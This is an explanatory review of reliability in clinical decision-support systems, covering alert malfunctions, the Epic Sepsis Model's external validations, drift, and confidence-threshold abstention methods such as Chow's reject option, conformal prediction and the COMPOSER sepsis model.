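# Selective abstention and circuit breakers in clinical decision-support systems

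## Clinical decision support and why its reliability changes

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or risk estimates. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the hospital's database of diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and notes. Its output appears on screen while a doctor, nurse or pharmacist is deciding what to do. The advice can get worse after launch with no visible fault, because drug codes change, software upgrades go wrong, and patients differ from those of earlier years. Hospitals can respond by withholding individual recommendations, temporarily shutting down the whole system, and rerunning old cases to find out what happened.

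The most mature CDS consists of fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as software that applies if/then logic to patient data. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes one such rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Amiodarone is a heart-rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid.

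Risk models calculate risk from many variables instead of checking a single condition. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the Epic model was first released in 2018 and that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

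A newer kind of CDS is an assistant built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. A doctor might ask it which antibiotic suits a patient with a penicillin allergy and failing kidneys, and receive a paragraph of advice that draws on the patient's chart. An engineer can't read through the assistant's workings to see why it gave that advice, as they could with a fixed rule that fired, and the same question may produce a different answer on another day.

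### Confidence, calibration and drift

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that a given output is correct. A fixed rule either fires or does not, so it provides no such estimate. A risk model produces a number that looks like a probability, but the number can be used as one only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities closely match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them develop the condition.

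A model's ability to rank patients correctly is separate from its calibration and is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Halving every score in a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC.

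Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 from the second version of Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Yet when they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the calibration error was only 0.05 under one common definition of sepsis. This is probably because most patients have low scores and low risk, so the small gaps between their scores and their actual risk dominate the average and hide larger gaps among patients with high scores. A system that withholds recommendations below some level of confidence needs good calibration near that level, and an average over all patients is poor evidence of it.

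Drift is a change in patients, data or practice after deployment that alters how well the system works. To detect it, a hospital has to measure performance repeatedly over a monitoring window, which is a fixed period or number of cases. The hospital can start measuring before any clinician relies on the output by running the system in shadow mode, where the software processes live cases but clinicians do not see the results.

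In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, stored a model's scores for 198,494 hospital encounters between March and August 2024 without showing them to clinicians. The researchers calculated the AUROC for each week and detected no drift. However, less than six months is a short time to look for drift, and nobody changed the model's version or settings during that period. Still, hiding the scores, known as shadow mode, gave a cleaner measurement than live use would have, because visible alerts change what clinicians do and therefore the outcomes used to evaluate the model.

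### Alerts that broke when something else changed

The amiodarone reminder failed so slowly that nobody noticed for more than three years. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued, but patients who started the drug after the change got none. Because the rule waits a year before it fires, the change had no effect for the first twelve months. The number of reminders then fell gradually as old patients came off the drug and new ones went on it. In February 2013 one of the investigators discovered the fault by chance, when the reminder did not appear during a demonstration of the system. The team repaired it the next day.

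Wright and colleagues estimated how many reminders were missed by fitting a linear trend to the periods of normal operation, adjusting for weekends, and comparing its projection with the actual count. The reminder fired 23,519 times against an expected 33,293, a shortfall of 9,774.

The team then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires for children, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Someone had added two clauses to the rule, apparently by mistake, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking. Neither clause specified a value to match, so both were always false and the rule could not fire until someone removed them. The team estimated that the system failed to issue 176,708 reminders over 850 days. The manual change log had no entry for either edit, and a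 software fault had damaged the automatic log, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

Two other failures at the same hospital produced too many alerts. In the first, a software upgrade included a minor cleanup of the code that handles reminders, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Across the system, alerts fired 1,240,017 times, compared with the 380,835 predicted from the trend. In the second, a server restart caused an external service that sorts drugs into classes to report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet group, which includes aspirin. The CDS then recommended starting antiplatelet treatment for heart patients who were already on it. This lasted 19 days and produced 94,343 alerts, compared with an expected 24,751. Users complained about both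 failures almost immediately, but the teams needed weeks to find the causes.

These are counts of alerts. One patient can set off the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected is smaller, probably much smaller for the lead reminder.

Brigham and Women's was unusual mainly in how closely its staff looked for malfunctions. When Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospital software, 27 of the 29 who replied (93%) had seen at least one CDS malfunction, and about two-thirds saw one at least once a year. Eighteen blamed an upgrade of the record software, and 18 blamed a change in data codes or fields. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and those who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the 93% is not a reliable estimate for hospitals in general. But the causes match those in the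 Boston cases and recur elsewhere. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine cases from a range of healthcare organisations, some with false alerts and some with missing ones, all connected with how the software records the way a drug enters the body.

A new alert can also be faulty from its first day, without any change to the record system. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that interrupted clinicians' work. It fired 1,866 times in five days, clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation removed it within ten days. The review found that the intended users had too little involvement, testing was loose, and committee review and monitoring had gaps, even though the organisation had well-established procedures for all of these.

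### The Epic Sepsis Model outside its developer's data

A rule that breaks has usually worked before, but the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model raises the concern that a system may never have been as reliable as documented. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations.

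Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

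Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of the federal agencies, and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question. His criticism seems fair, because a model that recognises sepsis only after the doctor has started treating it can score well without helping anyone.

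The gap between 0.63 and 0.83 came from a different target and a different hospital, so it is not evidence of drift. Results varied a good deal between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external validations of the first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

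In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned on each health system's past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) validated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after it had gone live, while the old version ran silently alongside it. The new version performed better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Most of its alerts were still false: with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed for that sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so an alert could perform very differently if a hospital copied its threshold from another.

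These figures come from live care, where the alerts themselves can bias the results. The researchers' definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their historical levels after the sites changed versions, so this bias was probably small. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

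Measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions and obtained AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A hospital that changed its definition between two monitoring windows could see AUROC fall or rise without any real change in the model's performance.

The first version has stayed in use despite better evidence. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, and 95 were using the second version.

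### Lasting decline and intermittent failure

A lasting decline continues until somebody repairs, retrains or retires the system. Switching the amiodarone rule off for a month and then on again, for example, would have achieved nothing, because the wrong code would still have been there. An intermittent failure passes but may come back. During the 19 days of antiplatelet alerts, the fault was in the service that fed the rule, not in the rule itself, so a hospital could reasonably have suspended the alert and restored it once the drug classes were right again. A model that is poor from the start, as the first sepsis model was at Michigan, is best caught before launch with a trial in shadow mode on local patients, since neither remedy suits it.

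A lasting decline and a temporary failure can look the same in the first bad week. Some failures also produce no output to examine. The amiodarone reminders that did appear were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those would have passed the rule every week for three years. Monitoring therefore has to include patients for whom the system produced no alert.

### An invented sepsis alert

Suppose that a hospital runs a sepsis alert which recommends, for each patient, either an immediate assessment for sepsis or no action. Every week reviewers take 50 of these recommendations at random and judge whether each was right. When the alert is healthy its true error rate is 5%, and when it is degraded the rate is 15%. The week is the monitoring window, and a week fails if it contains five or more errors. On average a healthy week has 2.5 errors and a degraded one 7.5, but chance blurs the difference.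 If the errors are independent of one another, the binomial distribution gives these odds:

| True state of the alert | Error rate | Chance that a week passes | Chance that a week fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | about 90% | about 10% |
| Degraded | 15% | about 11% | about 89% |

The hospital has four controls. Abstention applies to a single patient. When the system's confidence falls below a set limit, the screen shows that there is no recommendation for this case, and the clinician decides without one. A circuit breaker suspends or restricts the whole alert for every patient when failures pass a set limit. A healthy alert fails about one week in ten by chance, so that limit should be set with this in mind. Return to service requires a run of clean windows, which are weeks in which the alert works in shadow mode and every pre-set performance and data check passes. Replay reruns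 stored cases with the inputs and settings of the time. If a patient's family asks in June why no warning appeared in March, the hospital can use replay to test whether the alert was wrong, withheld or out of service that day, provided it kept the records.

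## Withholding a prediction below a confidence threshold: the theory since 1970

The theory of setting a confidence threshold for abstention began with machines that read characters. C. K. Chow derived the best possible rule in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more cases.

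### Chow's reject option

Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to an error, and d, a number between 0 and 1, to abstaining. The system should predict only when it gives the most likely answer a probability of at least 1 − d. If d is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, and the hospital treats ten withheld recommendations as being as bad as one wrong one. The hypothetical sepsis alert would then recommend an assessment when the risk is 90% or more, recommend no action when it is 10% or less, and abstain in between.

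The rule is optimal because the total loss is the sum of the losses for each patient, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each patient also minimizes the expected total. For a patient with a top probability of 0.97, predicting has an expected loss of 0.03 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, so the system should predict. At 0.85, the expected loss from predicting is 0.15, so the system should abstain.

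Errors in practice are rarely equally serious. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any set of losses assigned to the outcomes. The system should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, unless abstaining has a lower loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed sepsis case, 0.1 for a needless assessment and 0.05 for a withheld recommendation. For a patient with sepsis risk p, advising no action has an expected loss of p, and advising an assessment has an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − p). Both exceed 0.05 when p is between 5% and 50%, so the system should abstain in that range. It would therefore make no recommendation for a patient at 8% risk, whereas the simpler rule, which treats all errors as equal, would have advised no action.

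Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose that lowering d from 0.11 to 0.10 makes the system withhold predictions for 20 more patients. Their top probabilities lie between 0.89 and 0.90, so about two of the 20 predictions would have been wrong. Adding up the errors from such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without requiring confirmed diagnoses.

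All of this assumes that the probabilities are right, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in practice they seldom are. If a model gives 100 patients a top probability of 0.92 but is right about only 80 of them, showing those predictions produces 20 errors, while withholding them would have been only as bad as 10 errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) demonstrated that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

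Errors in the estimated probabilities affect the rule's decision only when they move a patient across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with an abstention penalty of 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

A hospital may be unable to assign a loss to withholding a recommendation, especially in the same units as a missed diagnosis. It can instead set a maximum error rate and show as many recommendations as possible, or set a minimum number to show and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which withholds a recommendation when its expected loss exceeds a threshold, and that they differ only in the threshold's value. They knew of no earlier formal statement of the version with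 a fixed minimum, although *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits Chow with solving it in 1957.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Selective prediction combines a predictor with a rule for when to show its output. Two numbers describe how well it works: coverage, the share of cases for which the system gives a recommendation, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

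Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 patients, an error rate of 8%. The hospital withholds the 200 least confident predictions, which include 50 of the errors. Coverage is now 80%, and 30 errors remain among 800 recommendations, so selective risk is 3.75%. Withholding 200 predictions at random would have removed about 16 errors and left the rate at 8%. With a perfect confidence score, the hospital could have removed all 80 errors by withholding only 80 predictions.

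The 50 errors have not necessarily gone away, since clinicians decide those 200 cases without advice and may get some of them wrong.

Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the curve separates how often the model is right from how well its confidence identifies its errors. Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which equals the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A hospital that plans to run at 80% coverage should look at the curve near 80%, because the average includes coverage levels it will never use.

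### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The 3.75% came from one sample of patients, so the true rate could be higher. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that keeps selective risk under a chosen limit with a stated probability. A hospital that wanted 95% confidence that its selective risk was below 5% would use the procedure as follows.

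1. Set aside cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model, and rank them by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the ranking, and count the cases above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from the binomial distribution. The bound is the error rate at which so few errors would occur by luck only 5% of the time.
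4. If the bound is under the limit, try a lower threshold to show more recommendations. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each try halves the remaining range, so 1,000 cases need at most ten tries.
5. Divide the 5% by the number of tries, because every extra try is another chance to be misled by luck. With ten tries, each bound must allow only a 0.5% chance of error.

The 800 recommendations with 30 errors have an observed error rate of 3.75%. If the hospital had fixed that threshold in advance and tested nothing else, the bound would be about 5.05%, just over the limit. Correcting for ten tries raises it to about 5.8%. If a stricter threshold left 600 recommendations with 12 errors, an observed rate of 2%, the corrected bound would be about 4.0%, which passes. Meeting the guarantee would then reduce coverage from 80% to 60%.

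The procedure works with any confidence score, but a poor score leaves fewer recommendations to show. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with an error limit of 1% at 99.9% confidence. The network answered for 79% of separate test pictures, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, which is much harder, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while answering for almost 60% of the pictures, but this counted an answer as correct if any of the network's five best guesses was right.

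The limit applies to the average over all recommendations shown, so a subgroup of patients can have a far higher error rate while the hospital as a whole stays under 5%.

### Conformal prediction sets as an abstention rule

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, say it works with almost any model, even one whose probabilities are poorly calibrated.

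The hospital again starts with held-out cases. It gives each one a score for how badly the model's output fitted the true answer, commonly 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that answer. For a 90% guarantee from 1,000 cases, the cutoff is the 901st smallest score. When a new patient arrives, the system calculates a score for each possible answer and keeps every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

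If the cutoff is 0.8, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. A patient with a 5% risk of sepsis gets a set containing only "no sepsis", and a patient with a 40% risk gets both answers. A more accurate model might have a cutoff of 0.3, so an answer would need a probability of at least 0.7, and the patient at 40% would get an empty set. Kompa and colleagues note that an empty set can serve as abstention. A set with both answers is equally useless as advice, and Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, gave that as their reason for having a model abstain instead. The natural rule for a yes-or-no question is therefore to show a recommendation only when the set has exactly one member. With this score and two answers, that rule amounts to a threshold on the top probability, and the conformal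 method only sets its value.

The 90% figure applies to all the sets together, including those the clinician never sees as advice. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients get a set containing both answers. Those sets always contain the truth, so the 100 permitted failures can all fall among the other 700 patients, in which case 14% of the recommendations shown would be wrong. A hospital that wants to limit selective risk needs the binomial procedure, or a version of the conformal method designed for the cases that remain after abstention.

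The guarantee also does not hold for each individual. Kompa and colleagues compare it to quoting the average five-year survival for a cancer instead of a forecast based on the patient's own features. They report that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual without further assumptions.

### When future patients stop resembling the held-out ones

Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. The binomial procedure requires the cases to be independent draws from one fixed population. Conformal prediction needs the slightly weaker condition that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Drift violates both conditions, and neither calculation can detect it.

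Suppose a hospital changes its test for lactate, which builds up in the blood during sepsis, and the new readings are lower. The model then confidently predicts "no sepsis" for patients who have it. These predictions clear the threshold, so coverage and the error rate both rise. A manager who tracked only the number of withheld recommendations would think the system had improved.

According to Kompa and colleagues, an extension of conformal prediction can restore the guarantee when drift changes the mix of patients but not the relation between their data and their outcomes. The extension does not cover the lactate example, because the same reading now means something different.

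In a March 2026 preprint, *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the confidence score has no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which predictions are right more often than those above the band. Doku calls the condition straightforward and says its value is practical, because a hospital can check it by sorting held-out cases into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

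The paper's main claim is that how well a confidence threshold works depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Doku calls uncertainty structural when the system has too little data about a case, as with a new patient or a rare diagnosis, and contextual when the world has changed or the data omit something that matters. Thresholds should work for structural uncertainty but may fail for contextual uncertainty, because a long history contains little information about a recent change.

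Confidence thresholds improved accuracy in the clinical test. Doku used 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records, to train and test a model that assigns each stay to one of 12 care pathways, as a step towards deciding which requests for insurance approval need manual review. With no abstention, the model was right 35% of the time. At a threshold of 0.6, it was right 86% of the time but made predictions for only 8% of stays. At 0.95, it was right 98.6% of the time and made predictions for 0.9% of stays. Accuracy rose from each of the five confidence bands to the next.

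Doku describes the highest threshold as approaching the reliability that fully automated decisions need in the clearest cases. This claim is too strong, because it rests on about 90 stays with roughly one error, which puts the binomial upper bound on the error rate at about 5%. The five bands also add up to 10,000 stays, the same number he used to train the model, so the figures may overstate the model's accuracy.

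The failure appears only in film ratings. Doku trained a model to predict how many stars a person would give a film, and assigned higher confidence to predictions where the person and the film already had more ratings. He then withheld the least confident predictions and measured the typical error of the rest, in stars.

| Test cases and confidence score | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
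|---|---|---|---|
| New users, rating counts | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings, rating counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, random withholding | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings, time and pace of recent ratings | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings, disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

For users absent from the training data, each step of abstention reduced the error. For ratings made after the training period, withholding up to 10% of the predictions reduced the error, but withholding more increased it, and withholding a quarter was worse than withholding none. Scores based on recent activity or disagreement between models did better, though neither reduced the error at every step. The differences were small, at most a few hundredths of a star.

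Doku also tried to fix the threshold by recalculating it on recent data, and reports that this raised the average error slightly, from 1.028 to 1.032. The whole increase comes from the first of four blocks of test ratings, where there was no earlier block to use for recalculation. In the other three, the two methods differ by no more than 0.001, which suggests that recalculation made no difference. This would be expected, because moving a threshold changes how many cases the system withholds but cannot correct a score that ranks the cases in the wrong order.

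Another common approach, training a classifier to identify in advance the predictions with the largest errors, also did badly. The AUROC of Doku's classifier fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data.

Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure comes mainly from this single set of film ratings and that nobody has tested the method in live use. Rating counts are also a cruder score than the probabilities that most clinical models produce. The paper gives good reason to check a threshold against data from after the training period, but it does not show that thresholds fail in hospitals when practice changes.

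### Unequal errors and unequal abstention

Abstention can improve average performance while leaving one group of patients no better off. For example, 100 of the same 1,000 patients might belong to a minority for whom the model works badly.

| | All predictions | Shown after abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 45 errors in 900 (5%) | 5 errors in 730 (0.7%) | 81% |
| Minority | 35 errors in 100 (35%) | 25 errors in 70 (36%) | 70% |
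| Everyone | 80 errors in 1,000 (8%) | 30 errors in 800 (3.75%) | 80% |

The overall error rate has more than halved, almost entirely because of improvement among majority patients. Minority patients receive fewer recommendations than before, and those they receive are slightly less reliable.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data. One of their five datasets held 156,848 chest X-rays, from which a model had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated.

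In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy fell in a set of celebrity photographs, and in the X-rays it rose a little at times and fell at others. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

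Confident errors explain the difference. A threshold removes the model's least confident predictions, so it helps a group only if that group's errors are mostly low-confidence. A model that has learned to look for a tube is often confidently wrong about patients without one. Jones and colleagues treated confidence scores as negative when the prediction was wrong. They proved that if a group's scores then follow a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. The X-ray group started above 50%, but the proof does not cover it because its distribution was skewed towards confident errors.

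They then compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions after abstaining but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did worse for the weakest group. The remedy that worked best was to train the model, before adding abstention, to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps between groups remained on the X-ray data. This method needs a group label for every training case, which a hospital may not have.

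A hospital might try to withhold predictions equally often from every group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that withholding rates are equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. Equal rates at one particular threshold are easier to achieve, but they would not make the error rates equal. The difficulty is greatest for small groups because, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) observes, models tend to be less certain about patients who are rare in their training data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes dropping the confidence threshold and abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers, so that a group does not lose its predictions merely because it is small.

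A hospital can also apply the binomial bound to each group separately, but small groups often have too few cases. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 5%, the hospital needs at least 59 held-out recommendations for that group with no errors.

### What each source of confidence can catch

A threshold can work only as well as the confidence score it is applied to, and different scores respond to different problems. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a case is familiar but more than one prediction is plausible, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data.

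| Source of confidence | What it measures | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | How strongly the model favours one answer | Ambiguous cases | Unfamiliar patients about whom the model is confident |
| Dropout | How much the answer varies when parts of the network are switched off at random | Unstable answers | Shortcuts learned by the whole network |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among separately trained models | Cases with little training data, and some drift | Errors that all the models share |
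| Out-of-distribution score | Distance from the training data | New kinds of patient, changed codes or units | Ambiguous cases, and changes in practice that leave the data looking normal |

Using the top probability as the confidence score requires no extra computation, and it is hard to outperform on data similar to the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with dropout and found almost no difference on the small photographs. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the top probability and more than 20% with dropout.

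The top probability doesn't show how firmly the data support the estimate. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 simple heart-disease models, each on a different random resample of the same records, and compared their estimates for two patients. The average risks were 55% and 65%, but the estimates for the second patient varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6. Kompa and colleagues suggest collecting more information about a patient whose estimates vary this much before making a decision. Ensembles use the same idea but require training several models. The same paper reports that both ensembles and dropout give good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data.

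Neither dropout nor ensembling reliably corrects a learned shortcut. Jones and colleagues repeated their experiments with dropout and found similar gaps between groups. An ensemble trained on the same X-rays would probably have the same weakness, since every member could learn to rely on the tube.

Out-of-distribution scores are the natural choice for the lactate example if the new readings differ noticeably from the system's training data. If the readings stay within the normal range, no score in the table is certain to change, and the hospital will learn of the problem only by comparing predictions with patient outcomes. Adding more signals to the confidence score does not always improve it. When Doku combined rating counts with recent activity, the error rose more often as the system abstained than with recent activity alone, because the counts dominated the combined score.

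## Clinical systems that withhold recommendations

In 2021 a team at the University of California San Diego published COMPOSER, a sepsis model that returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score when a patient's data look unfamiliar. The university's emergency departments began using it in December 2022. By then, radiologists in Germany had been using mammography software that labels only the examinations it can classify with confidence for more than a year. Both systems have been studied in live care, but neither study compared the same software with and without abstention, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from abstaining.

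### How COMPOSER identifies an unfamiliar patient

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from 40 vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. It is designed to give warning 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect sepsis. The model was tested on the records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital.

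Many of those values are old or missing at any given hour. The model carries the last result forward but shrinks it towards the average as it ages. At the setting from which training starts, a day-old result counts for 54% of a fresh one, and training then adjusts the rate for each variable. The check for unfamiliar patients comes next:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's data into 40 numbers.
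2. The software compares these numbers with two reference sets from the training data, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of stored cases that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
4. If that share is above 5% for either set, the patient gets a risk score. If it is 5% or less for both, the result is "indeterminate".

The sepsis model withholds a score when a patient resembles neither the septic nor the non-septic reference cases, which leaves the conformal prediction set empty. A patient who resembles both groups still gets a score, so the check screens out unfamiliar cases but not ambiguous ones.

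The usual conformal guarantee does not apply to the 5%, because ordinary patients are not exchangeable with the selected reference cases. The team chose these cases by how much data they lacked and how badly the model misjudged them, and kept the selection that worked best when missed sepsis counted more heavily than false alarms. Many more than 5% of ordinary patients failed the check. In intensive care, COMPOSER withheld a score for 25% to 28% of the hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% of the hours with it. In the emergency departments, the ranges were 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%, respectively. In the median group, the model rejected every sepsis hour for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

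At Emory, which supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network using the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. COMPOSER's AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.910 for the simpler network.

It is unclear how much of COMPOSER's improvement over the simpler network came from abstention, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of old results. The study covers over 6 million hourly predictions, but the counts published with the accuracy figures add up to about 4.9 million, which suggests that those figures exclude the indeterminate hours. Excluding them is the proper way to measure selective risk, but it gives COMPOSER an advantage over a model that had to make a prediction every hour. The false-alarm figures are also hard to reconcile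 with the share of alarms that were correct, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Removing 85% of the false alarms while catching a similar number of sepsis cases should have raised that share much more.

Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with the Epic sepsis model then in use at UC San Diego. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.132 for the Epic model. In the emergency department, where the hospital later deployed COMPOSER, the rates were nearly equal at 0.047 and 0.05.

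### COMPOSER in live care

In the two emergency departments, a COMPOSER score above the threshold triggers an alert when a nurse opens the patient's chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before launch and 9.5% after.

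The headline result is a larger fall, of 1.9 percentage points. The team estimated it by training a statistical model on monthly data from before the launch, adjusting for season, COVID-19, age, other illnesses and how sick patients were on arrival. The model forecast that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not happen. The result depends on this forecast, which may be right, since the five months after launch ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter.

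The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. Both departments launched the alert at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Staff had also spent about half a year preparing with training sessions and surveys, which may itself have improved sepsis care. After launch, staff completed the recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

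As with Epic's second version, the alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because the study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If more mild cases met the definition after launch, mortality would fall even if the alert saved no one. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter infections could account for the increase. Patients' severity scores and lactate levels at onset were also unchanged, which makes a shift toward milder cases less likely.

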